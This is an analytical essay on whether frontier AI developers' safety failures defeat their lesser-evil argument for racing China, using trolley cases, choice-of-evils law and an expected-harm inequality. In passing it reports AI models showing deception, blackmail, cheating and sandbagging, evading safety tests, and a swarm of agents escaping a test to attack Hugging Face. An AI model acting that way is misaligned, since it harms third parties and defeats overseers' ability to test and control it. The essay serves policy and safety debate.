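# When a Developer's Own Safety Failures Undermine the Case for Racing an Authoritarian Rival

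## The case for racing an authoritarian rival

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence say openly that it could do enormous harm. One reason they give for building it anyway is that if careful developers in democratic countries hold back, the Chinese state and the companies under its control will build the same systems first, leaving the world worse off than if the careful developers had gone ahead. Politicians in Washington use a version of this argument against proposals to slow the industry down. In this report, the racer is the company or country that speeds up its work to stay ahead, and the rival is the authoritarian state whose victory the racer says it must prevent, along with that state's developers.

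Most people who make the case for racing accept that the technology is dangerous. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general AI models. Criminals or governments may misuse these models, for instance to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The models may also be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims, or use means, that their developers did not intend. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares training a model to growing something rather than building it, and he lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that have already appeared. The worst case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards,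 or a halt.

The best-known early version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to match human AI researchers by about 2027 and to go far beyond human ability soon afterwards. He thought the first state to get there would hold a decisive military advantage. He argued that China could still win, partly by stealing American research, and that a healthy American lead would leave some room for caution. He did not trust the companies with this work, thought their security was dismal, and expected the US government to take it over.

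Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI may give whoever builds it first decisive power over everyone else.
2. An authoritarian rival is trying to build it and might get there first.
3. The rival's victory would be far worse than the racer's.
4. Racing makes the rival's victory less likely.
5. The racer is safer and more accountable than the rival.

The racer concludes that it may race, and perhaps must, despite the danger. Hardly anyone writes the argument out like this. Its claims are scattered across essays, testimony and interviews, and the same person will argue strongly for a claim in one place and qualify it in another.

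### Who asserts what

Amodei illustrates the claim about decisive power with what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. This is his image for "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if such a country appeared around 2027. One of his answers is that its owner, "a dictator or rogue corporate actor", might dominate the world. A year earlier, Amodei (2025) was more hopeful, writing in the Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to win a historic advantage for the United States and the free world.

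The fullest account of how a lead in AI would turn into power is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026). Anthropic expects that a government with a new model could put its military uses into the field within weeks. AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would widen into a lead in those technologies. Yet Anthropic also warns that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line, after which one side has won for good, and it expects a continuing contest. A lead in such a contest is much weaker than decisive power. Anyone racing who accepts this has less excuse for emergency measures, since a rival who pulls ahead for a few months has not won. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard questions even whether better models would translate into military strength, since producing a fleet of drones also requires people to source minerals, build factories,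 train engineers and move equipment.

The evidence that China is trying to build such systems is stronger. Anthropic describes it as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories chasing the frontier, and says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's January essay calling China the country with "the greatest likelihood of surpassing" the United States. It is less clear that China is trying to be *first*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow". In this account, China accepts a gap of one or two years in models for about ten years, while its chip industry catches up, and makes up ground in applications. If that reading is right, China is not planning the victory that racing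 is meant to prevent. Anthropic's worry would still hold in a weaker form, because in its bad scenario for 2028 Chinese models trail by a few months while China spreads them faster through its army, economy and export markets.

Anthropic's main argument for why a Chinese victory would be far worse is that dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish others, and those people can refuse, but powerful AI could remove the need for them. Anthropic cites the surveillance of Xinjiang as the existing model, and also points to state hacking abroad and the export of surveillance technology to other autocrats. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds a military argument, which Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects would be able to dominate democracies by force, for example with AI-driven drones.

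Critics find the comparison less obvious. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Amodei's argument strange, since he concedes that the Chinese people themselves are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. The objection has some force, because Beijing could repress its own citizens even with a model that came second, so outsiders' main concern is how it would behave abroad. *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a long critique of the January essay, adds that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. Neither point shows that an American and a Chinese victory would be equally bad, but defenders of racing still have to explain what would restrain an American winner, and the fact that the United States is a democracy is only part of an answer.

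The claim that racing helps has prominent supporters. In September 2026 President Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei called the objection that China will jump ahead if America slows down "absolutely correct". But Anthropic mostly recommends holding China back. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, named access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The May paper calls for tighter export controls, action against smuggling, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

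These texts make a much better case for holding a rival back than for running faster oneself. If Chinese laboratories stay close partly by copying American models, as Anthropic says they do, then every stronger American model gives them something better to copy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he offers this as a reason not to stop, in an essay that asks the industry to slow down. He denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. Drawing on a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Bauschard warns that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became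 permanent.

The racer hopes to protect its lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of the rival's, but estimates of that lead differ. On 30 November Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the gap at about six months early in the year, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* (2026). Anthropic's own paper in May gave an estimate of "at least several months", called such estimates uncertain, and argued that the right policies could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Astral Codex Ten estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power gives it a lead of one to two years. The Korea Times reports that Chinese models are by some measures just as capable as American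 ones.

Part of this spread comes from measuring different things, since a country can have far more chips but only slightly better models. Part may come from what the speaker is arguing for. Amodei gave his figure while explaining how much a six-week training delay would hurt his company, and a delay looks worse when the lead is shorter.

### Why the racer's own conduct carries the weight

Anthropic and Amodei both assert that American developers are safer than Chinese ones. Anthropic's May paper says that safety practice in Chinese laboratories falls short of practice in American ones, and cites how few Chinese laboratories publish safety tests. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), makes a stronger claim, quoted by Bauschard, that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Elsewhere Amodei is more guarded. Euronews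 (2026) notes that his January essay names democracies and AI companies among the actors who could misuse the technology, and Mike Magee, writing on The Health Care Blog, quotes him calling the companies "the next tier of risk". The September essay's praise of careful prevention is also in tension with its own account of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The essay adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

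Suppose the claim about the racer's conduct is false but the rest of the argument is true: AI brings decisive power, China wants it, a Chinese victory would be terrible, and racing makes one less likely. Suppose also that the racer is as likely as the rival to lose control of what it builds. A system that nobody controls does not serve the government of the country where it was trained, so in that case it makes no difference which side built it first. Racing changes who takes the risk without reducing it, and probably brings it closer, because, as Anthropic itself argues, companies in a neck-and-neck contest feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures. Comparisons between an American and a Chinese victory tend to leave this case out and assume that each winner controls its AI. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national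 strength, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

Accountability matters in the opposite case, where the AI stays under control. The winner then has enormous power, and the racer's victory is better than the rival's only if voters, courts or regulators can check how the racer uses that power. Amodei lists rogue companies alongside dictators among those who might seize power.

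A defender of racing can reply that a careless democracy is still better than an equally careless dictatorship, since both might lose control but only the dictatorship would use a controlled system to crush dissent. This seems right to me as a ranking of winners, provided the democracy can restrain its own companies. It doesn't yet justify racing, though, because racing adds danger of its own, and we would have to calculate how much safer the racer must be to make up for it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy depends on good operations and moderate caution being enough to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and that Anthropic's best practice is still woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts the condition, at least in principle, since he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

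The racer's conduct matters so much partly because China could make much of the rest of the argument equally well. Each side can cite the other's progress as a reason to hurry. The Korea Times reports that Chen Yixin, a Chinese official, warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" threatens political security and critical infrastructure, a day after Amodei's September essay warned of a Chinese lead.

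### Three races under one name

Defenders of racing often treat three contests as one. Anthropic's May paper shifts within a few lines from America and its allies to "a small number of AI labs" to democracies in general, as though they were a single competitor in the lead. Amodei's September plan separates the contests. He asks each company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee; he asks companies and governments within democracies to agree on common standards and limits; and he asks democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The distinction matters because a lapse does different damage in each contest. A lapse here means an observed failure by the racer to be as careful or accountable as it claims to be in its case for racing.

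Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the others compete with one another for customers, staff and investors, and by Amodei's estimate they are rarely more than a few months apart. Rivalry with China explains little of this competition. If one of them dropped out, another American company would take its place at the front within months, and the Chinese laboratories would have gained almost nothing. A company that cites China as its reason for going fast must therefore also argue that it is more careful than the American competitor that would replace it. Amodei has made this argument, saying at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic's commitments had held up well so far and contrasting this with the behaviour of some other companies. He also thinks that a responsible company raises standards across the industry, because recruits who choose it for its good practices tell the firms they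 turned down. A safety lapse does the most harm to this kind of claim, because it removes the company's advantage over its replacement and gives competitors an example of a lower standard.

When American companies race Chinese ones as a group, one company's safety failure is weaker evidence against racing, because the other American companies may have behaved well and Chinese companies may be less careful. But one developer losing control of a system is enough to cause the harm, so on this risk the group is hardly safer than its least careful member. Amodei comes close to saying so when he writes that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to them.

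A state's claim to be the better racer rests largely on its laws, courts, inspectors and elections, and only indirectly on how private engineers behave. A safety failure at an American company therefore need not count against the United States. If officials find the failure, publish it and force a repair, that is evidence that American supervision works. The failure does count against the state if officials knew and did nothing, or had no way to find out. A developer can therefore lose its own claim to race while its country keeps one. Washington could restrain a careless company and let another continue, perhaps losing a few months of its lead.

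## What can cancel a lesser-evil justification

The case for racing is what moral philosophers call a lesser-evil justification. It holds that an act that harms people, or puts them at risk, is permissible because it prevents a substantially worse outcome. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a passer-by can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one man who cannot get out of the way. Most philosophers think she may divert it, even though the man has a right not to be killed and has done nothing to lose that right.

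A lesser-evil justification holds only if the harm prevented is much greater than the harm done, and the stronger the right at stake, the greater the margin must be. Few people would let the passer-by kill one person to save two. Many who would pull the switch to save five would refuse to push a man in front of the trolley to stop it, since that uses his death as a means, whereas the man on the sidetrack dies as a side effect. The act must also be necessary, so the passer-by may not pull the switch if she could save the five by shouting to them. And it must be likely to work, because if it fails, one more person dies and no one is saved.

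### Racing under these conditions

Any catastrophe caused by racing would be a side effect, like the death on the sidetrack in the trolley problem, and not a means to an end, which makes racing easier to justify. But the risk falls on nearly everyone alive, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the company head, the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström doesn't think medical rules of consent can apply here, since giving every person on Earth a veto would end most large engineering projects. He thinks the companies instead need a democratic mandate, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and that they don't have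 one.

Defenders of racing can reasonably reply that an AI race differs from the trolley problem, where one person dies to save five others. An uncontrolled American system and an uncontrolled Chinese one would endanger mostly the same people, including those in Lisbon or Nairobi. If the American path really is less dangerous, taking it doesn't sacrifice some people for others. It is more like operating on an unconscious patient who would otherwise probably die. This makes racing easier to defend than pulling the switch, but the defense depends even more on the claim that the racer is safer, since a surgeon has no reason to perform an operation as dangerous as the disease.

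A developer that defends racing as the lesser evil must weigh the dangers of racing against only the part of the evil of a Chinese victory that its own racing prevents. How far that benefit must exceed the dangers depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

The necessity of racing is harder to show. If export controls and the other measures Anthropic recommends would achieve most of what is needed to hold China back, racing adds danger for little benefit.

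Courts have long experience with defendants who plead a choice of evils. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* statute, the defence applies only where the harm is imminent. The harm need not be certain. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* discusses a ship's crew who threw passengers out of an overloaded boat when a rescue ship might have been minutes away. It explains that every defence of this type rests on probability, since nobody can be sure that an attacker will bring down a raised knife. So a racer doesn't have to prove that China would otherwise win. But the defence fails once the danger has passed. The notes to the statute describe a man who threw marijuana over a balcony railing and then claimed that he had hit his wife to protect her from the drug. The court refused the defence because the drug was already gone. Similarly, each measure that succeeds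 in holding the rival back leaves less for racing to prevent.

According to the commentary, a defendant also may not plead a choice of evils merely because he thinks a law is immoral or unwise. So an AI developer could not justify breaking a legal limit on training by pointing to China if the legislature had weighed the Chinese threat when it set the limit.

The condition that racing be likely to work is hard to meet because the rival reacts. Unlike a runaway trolley, a government that fears falling behind may speed up in response. Another Hawaii case was decided on this condition. A driver who fled a traffic stop, saying he feared for his own safety or his passenger's, lost the defence because driving away was not reasonably designed to avoid the harm he feared.

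Some racers go further and say that they *must* race. Philosophers disagree about whether lesser-evil justifications can ever create a duty. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that they ordinarily do. She treats these cases as rescues, and holds that people must rescue others when they can, unless they would have to sacrifice too much or violate someone's rights. She concludes that the passer-by in the trolley problem must pull the switch. Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, defends the more common view that pulling it is permitted but not required.

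One argument for the common opinion is that the reasons on each side can be roughly balanced without being exactly equal, so a small improvement to one side doesn't settle the choice. Someone torn between careers in law and philosophy will probably still be torn if the law firm raises the salary a little. Likewise, the passer-by might be free to flip the switch or not, whether it would save five lives or six. There would then be two thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that saving three people is enough to permit killing one as a side effect, and that saving more than fifteen makes it a duty. If the switch would save between three and fifteen people, she may do either.

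If this is right, a company can lose its duty to race long before it loses its permission to race. A lapse that makes it look somewhat less safe may leave racing defensible but defeat the claim that the company has no choice. This matters in practice because companies answer critics who ask them to slow down by saying they must race, and showing that racing is merely permissible does not answer those critics.

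### Outweighing, undercutting and forfeiture

A defeater is a fact that cancels a justification that would otherwise stand. The term comes from the theory of knowledge, where the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a wall looks red to you, which is normally a good reason to think it is red. If the painter tells you he painted it white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

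Pollock's distinction concerns beliefs, but it also applies to racing, because anyone who defends racing as the lesser evil relies on beliefs about which outcome is worse. It gives two ways a developer's safety lapse can defeat the case for racing, and the law on self-created emergencies suggests a third.

Suppose a police officer stops a car going through a town at twice the speed limit. The driver says that his passenger is badly hurt and will die without a surgeon, and that he used to drive an ambulance and knows how to go fast safely. If all this is true, he has a decent lesser-evil justification. Now suppose the officer smells alcohol on the driver's breath and sees that a front tyre is almost flat. The passenger still needs a surgeon, but driving at that speed is now more likely to kill someone than a ten-minute delay is. This is *outweighing*, in which a safety lapse increases the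 danger the racer poses until racing is no longer the lesser evil.

Suppose instead that the driver is sober and the tyres are sound, but the officer finds that he never worked on an ambulance. He may still be an excellent driver, but his supposed past job was the only reason to think that this car was safe at this speed. This is *undercutting*, in which the lapse removes the grounds for believing that the racer is safer without proving that it is not.

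Finally, suppose that the driver did work on an ambulance, but the man in the back seat is hurt because the driver knocked him down an hour earlier while racing a friend through the same streets. The man needs a surgeon just as badly, but the driver can no longer present the emergency as something that simply happened to him. This is *forfeiture*. A developer loses the right to justify racing by appealing to an emergency that it helped create.

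The same lapse can weaken the justification in more than one way. When a developer's agents break out of a test and attack another company, this raises the estimate of how dangerous the developer is and discredits the tests that were supposed to catch such behaviour. When a company weakens a safety commitment that it used to cite as a reason to trust it, the damage is mostly undercutting, since nothing may have gone wrong yet. A company whose releases drew others into the race can be accused of forfeiting the justification, however careful it has been since.

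To argue that a developer's safety failures outweigh the case for racing, a critic needs some estimate of the danger on both sides, which a single accident rarely provides. Arguing that the failures undercut the case is far easier, because the critic only has to discredit the evidence of safety. But this shows only that nobody has a good reason to think racing is right, not that it is wrong.

Whether that is enough depends on who bears the burden of proof. The officer doesn't have to prove that the driver is incompetent before making him slow down. The driver is putting other people at risk, so he has to justify it to them. Häggström applies the same rule to AI companies, which he thinks should have to show convincingly, before releasing a model, that the risk is small. He thinks they have failed, partly because a clever enough model could recognise a safety test and deceive the testers.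 He points out that when OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it listed sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, among the things it was not yet testing for.

That weakness would affect a Chinese developer's tests just as badly, but it does more harm to the racer, because the case for racing rests on a difference in safety. If nobody's tests can be trusted, an American company cannot use its tests as evidence of a difference and would need other evidence.

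### Emergencies of one's own making

Outweighing and undercutting are familiar from ordinary argument. Forfeiture is stranger, because it seems to make what is best now depend on what happened in the past. Lawyers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly over a clause in the Model Penal Code, a template criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to adopt or adapt. Section 3.02 sets out the choice-of-evils defence, and subsection 2, reprinted in the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, limits it. If a defendant "was reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation", or in judging that his conduct was necessary, he cannot use the defence against any charge for which that degree of fault is enough to convict.

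In the standard example, a camper carelessly starts a forest fire that threatens a town, then burns a farmer's field to make a firebreak, which saves the town. Under the Code, the camper can still plead the lesser evil if he is charged with deliberate arson, but not if he is charged with careless burning. He loses the defence only for crimes that require no more fault than carelessness. The drafters explained that they did not want to convict someone of an intentional crime when he had merely been careless.

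No prosecutor will charge a developer with racing, so the Code matters here for its careful analysis of a moral idea. In *Codifying Necessity*, Hoffheimer found that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact any general choice-of-evils defence, and he calls the Code's version bad law almost everywhere. States that do have the defence often restrict it more than the Code does. Under Colorado's statute, as it stood in the 1980s, a defendant lost the defence if any of his conduct had led to the emergency, whether or not he was to blame. New York required him to be free of fault, and did not distinguish between a camper who started a fire carelessly and one who started it on purpose.

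The classic study is Robinson's *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985). He admires the Code's attempt to fit the penalty to the fault but finds serious defects in it. One is that the Code doesn't specify what the defendant must have been careless about. The camper's fire began with a spark from a defective muffler, and he could have been careless about having a bad muffler, about its throwing off sparks, about the sparks starting a fire, or about the fire threatening a town and forcing him to burn a field. The Code also doesn't address people who create the emergency deliberately, so on a literal reading an arsonist would keep a defence that the careless camper loses.

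Robinson proposes to let everyone keep the defence and to punish the earlier act separately. Once the forest is burning, he argues, society wants anybody to make the firebreak, including the person who started the fire. Denying him the defence would discourage him from saving the town, and would let the farmer, who cares more about his crop than about the townspeople, lawfully stop him. It would also mean that if two people set fire to the same field side by side, the law could treat one as justified and the other as not. Robinson would instead hold the fire-starter liable for starting the fire, and for the damage to the field that he culpably brought about by doing so. Similarly, he argues that a speeding driver who has to choose between hitting two pedestrians and crashing into a grocery store is right to hit the store, but is liable for the damage because he was speeding.

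*Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher 2017) reports that most theorists side with Robinson, but most legal systems do not. *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (DeGirolami 2009) is the best defence of the legal systems' position. DeGirolami adapts a case he argued on appeal as a prosecutor in Massachusetts. Joe and Jane have been drinking, and Jane ends the evening with a head wound that won't stop bleeding. She says Joe stabbed her with a broken bottle, and he says he bumped into her by accident. He can't find a telephone and his neighbours are no help, so he drives her to hospital drunk. DeGirolami admits that denying Joe a necessity defence to drunk driving seems to penalise him for doing the right thing. But to call an act justified is to say that it was not wrongful and deserves no punishment, and he thinks a court cannot decide that without considering how the choice arose.

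DeGirolami would have the court *presume* that a defendant has no defence if he consciously did something criminal that directly caused the emergency. The defendant could overcome the presumption with evidence that he had not behaved in this way, that his behaviour had not directly caused the emergency, or that the harm he avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he did. The last exception matters most for AI, because racers say that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic. If they are right about the stakes, and right that racing is much the less dangerous course, DeGirolami's rule would allow their defence even if they had created the emergency themselves.

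### Blame and permissibility

The main objection to forfeiture is that the lesser evil is still the lesser evil, whoever is to blame for the choice. Alexander (2021) gives an example in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*. Alice hates Ben and wants to flood his farm. She blows up a dam, knowing that the water will now destroy a town unless she opens a valve that sends the river over Ben's land. Then she opens it. Alexander thinks she was right to open the valve, and may even have had a duty to, because she had put the town in danger. He also thinks she is guilty, because blowing up the dam was wicked. He sees no puzzle as long as we judge each act at the time the person did it.

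Alexander and Robinson are right about this, and it limits what forfeiture can do. If a Chinese victory would be far worse, and racing would prevent it at an acceptable risk, the racer's part in starting the contest doesn't make racing wrong. Even if an AI company is to blame for an emergency, it doesn't follow that the rest of us should let the emergency run its course.

But racing differs from the flooded valley in ways that make the developer's past conduct relevant again. Alice opens the valve once, and doing so doesn't breach another dam. A developer chooses again with every model it trains, and each choice may make the next emergency more urgent because competitors respond to it. Alexander's method judges each act when it happens, so a developer that releases a model to stay ahead has to answer for the release's contribution to the next emergency as well as its effect on the present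 one.

A developer's character also greatly affects what its systems do, whereas Alice's has no effect on where the water goes. If the developer created the emergency through carelessness, that is evidence about how it will handle the next model. A fault that forfeits nothing by itself may therefore still undercut the developer's claim to be safer. Similarly, the townspeople might let the camper light the firebreak but refuse to put him in charge of the fire brigade.

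An ordinary rescuer may refuse a rescue that demands too great a sacrifice, and Frowe accepts this even though she thinks that rescue is usually a duty. Someone who caused the danger has much less right to refuse. So a company that helped to start a race should accept losses that a blameless company could decline, such as a delayed product or market share lost to a competitor. It can't claim that racing is necessary while it has an alternative that only a blameless company could reject as too great a sacrifice.

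By competing with one another, American developers fairly clearly helped to create the emergency they cite to justify racing. Häggström describes how DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, how OpenAI's founders started a rival company partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and how the founders of Anthropic and xAI did the same because they distrusted OpenAI. The companies' leaders also can't say that they didn't know the danger. In 2023, Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent, and he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

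The charge is weaker for China, and it faces Robinson's question about the muffler. A company may have been reckless in building dangerous models without being reckless about drawing a foreign state into a contest, and the Chinese government had its own reasons for wanting the technology.

Much also depends on why China is hurrying. Alexander holds that a man who taunts someone may defend himself if that person then culpably tries to kill him. But if he intentionally or recklessly makes an innocent person fear for her life, and she reaches for a weapon, he may have an excuse when he fires but is still guilty of creating the situation. If Chinese leaders are racing to dominate other countries, American companies that spurred them on have lost little of their justification. If they are racing mainly because Americans have written that whoever wins will hold decisive power over everyone else,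 the Americans are closer to the man who frightened an innocent person into drawing a weapon. The outside evidence does not settle which explanation is closer to the truth, and both motives may be present.

The Code also limits the defence when someone carelessly judges that the act was necessary, and this limit may matter more than who started the race. A developer that is not to blame for the race can still be negligent in how it assesses it. Estimates of the American lead differ widely, and a company that adopts the most alarming one without checking it is at fault for misjudging the emergency.

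### "Someone worse will do it anyway"

The most common reply is the replaceability argument, that if the racer held back, someone else would take its place. One version says that refusing to race makes no difference because another company would do the same thing, and the other says that refusing makes things worse because the replacement would be less careful. Only the second version can support a lesser-evil justification, because in the first the racer prevents no greater evil.

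The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known example in 1973. George, a newly qualified chemist, has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the work will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously. Someone who counts only consequences will tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he objected even more to how easily such a person reaches it. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and that George can't treat his deepest commitments as one more item to be outweighed whenever other people are about to behave worse.

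Readers who think George should take the job can still reject the comparison with AI. The story has only one post, so George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking it. A developer that joins the race keeps nobody out, because the other American and Chinese companies go on working. The developer may slow the others by hiring their best researchers or winning their customers, or it may improve their habits by example, but those benefits have to be demonstrated case by case.

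George's reason for taking the weapons job is partly that he would work more slowly and reluctantly than the man who would otherwise have it. If after two years he is producing weapons as fast as that man would have, he no longer has that reason. A company that joined the race because it was more careful than its replacement would be loses its justification in the same way if its safety lapses make it just as bad. It can then argue only that someone else would do the same work anyway, so its own conduct makes no difference.

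Jonathan Glover examined that excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, yet the hundred villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person who takes part has caused a hundredth of it. Developers contribute to the pace of the race in much the same way. No single release may alter the contest with China, but the pressure to hurry comes entirely from releases, and each company is responsible for its share.

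Glover was unpersuaded by Alexander Solzhenitsyn's resolve that the lie may come into the world, but not through him, because a person who cares more about keeping out of an evil than about reducing it may be thinking too much about his own virtue. So the replaceability argument should be answered on its facts. A company that could make the outcome much better by taking part should not refuse just to keep itself out of wrongdoing.

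But the facts depend partly on who believes the argument. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses an invented company that builds computer emulations of human brains and mistreats them to make them safe. Someone might defend the company by pointing to the competition it faces, a rationale Bradley and Saad call "perversely self-fulfilling". If every company acts on it, together they create the competition each of them feared. If every company ignored it, the competition would ease and the rationale would lose its force. Häggström makes a similar charge against AI companies. He thinks the belief that someone else will do it, combined with short-term commercial incentives, explains their behaviour without excusing it. He compares them to people who always betray their partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the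 other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither did.

Bradley and Saad make this point cautiously and acknowledge that the ethics of technological races is difficult. A self-fulfilling belief can still be true. If the others will race whatever one company does, that company's restraint won't prevent a race, and it may simply lose. The argument therefore depends on whether the others respond. American companies plainly do, since their executives watch one another's releases closely and a single legislature could bind them all. The replaceability argument is weakest here, because what each company treats as fixed is largely the result of decisions that a few dozen people could change. China's response is much less certain. Its government might ignore an American slowdown or use it to catch up. But Häggström points out that those who say "but China" tend to forget that Chinese leaders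 are unlikely to be any keener than American ones to destroy the world. A rival who fears the same accident also has a reason to slow down, if it can be sure the other side won't cheat.

Bradley and Saad add that the leading company carries a special burden not to feed a dangerous race. The reason seems partly practical, since a leader can slow down somewhat and still be ahead, whereas a company in third place that slows down may only become irrelevant. Other companies are also trying to match the leader's pace. This is in tension with the usual case for racing, which holds that American companies are trustworthy guardians of the technology because they are ahead. If Bradley and Saad are right, a company's claim that it is forced to race is least believable when it is ahead, so it can't consistently cite its lead as a reason to trust it and also say it is only trying to keep up.

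## How much safer the racer must be

A developer deciding whether to race has to compare two gambles. If it races, it will probably build the most powerful AI first, but it may lose control of what it builds. If it holds back, the rival is more likely to be first, and the rival may also lose control, or keep control and use the power badly. Given estimates of these odds, simple arithmetic shows how much risk of its own failures a racer can accept before holding back becomes the better choice, and why some failures reduce that margin faster than others.

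### The inequality

Give every outcome a score for how bad it is. A score of 0 means that nobody loses control of the AI and nobody abuses it. A score of 1 means a catastrophe, in which most people die or humanity loses control for good. The comparison then needs six numbers:

- *a* and *r*, the chance of catastrophe if the racer is first and if the rival is first
- *E* and *D*, the harm that the racer and the rival would each do with their power if there is no catastrophe
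- *w* and *v*, the chance that the racer is first if it races and if it holds back

If the racer is first, the harm is 1 with probability a, and otherwise it is E. The expected harm is therefore

L_A = a + (1 − a)E

and if the rival is first it is

L_R = r + (1 − r)D.

Racing is the lesser evil when w·L_A + (1 − w)·L_R, calculated as if the racer races, is smaller than v·L_A + (1 − v)·L_R, calculated as if it holds back.

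Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.10 if the racer is first and 0.15 if the rival is first. If there is no catastrophe, the racer's power does harm of 0.05 and the rival's does harm of 0.3. The expected harm is then L_A = 0.145 with the racer first and L_R = 0.405 with the rival first. Suppose also that the racer is first with probability 0.8 if it races and 0.4 if it holds back. The expected harm is 0.197 if it races and 0.301 if it holds back, so racing is clearly better.

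Now suppose the racer turns out to be much more dangerous than this, with a at 0.25. Whether its case for racing still holds depends on why. If racing made the company skip work it would otherwise have done, a is 0.25 only if it races. If the company would have been just as careless at any speed, a is 0.25 whether or not it races.

| Illustrative case | a if racing | a if holding back | Harm if racing | Harm if holding back |
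|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lapse | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.197 | 0.301 |
| Racing causes the lapse | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.311 | 0.301 |
| The lapse would occur anyway | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.311 | 0.358 |

If racing causes the lapse, the case for racing fails, and the break-even point is about a = 0.237. If the lapse would happen anyway, the case holds until a exceeds about 0.374, where a victory for the racer is as bad as a victory for the rival.

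A company that is careless by nature has a better case for racing than one that racing has made careless, because holding back wouldn't make the naturally careless company any safer. If it held back, it would still have a 40% chance of being first, and its AI would be just as dangerous.

In this example, racing turns 40 rival victories in every hundred cases into victories for the racer. If racing also makes the racer's AI more dangerous, the added danger applies in all 80 cases where the racer is first, including the 40 where it would have been first anyway. Racing therefore stops being worthwhile if it adds more than about 14 percentage points of danger, compared with 27 for a fault the racer had all along. In general, for racing to be worthwhile, the rise in L_A that it causes, multiplied by w, must be less than (w − v) multiplied by the original gap between L_R and L_A.

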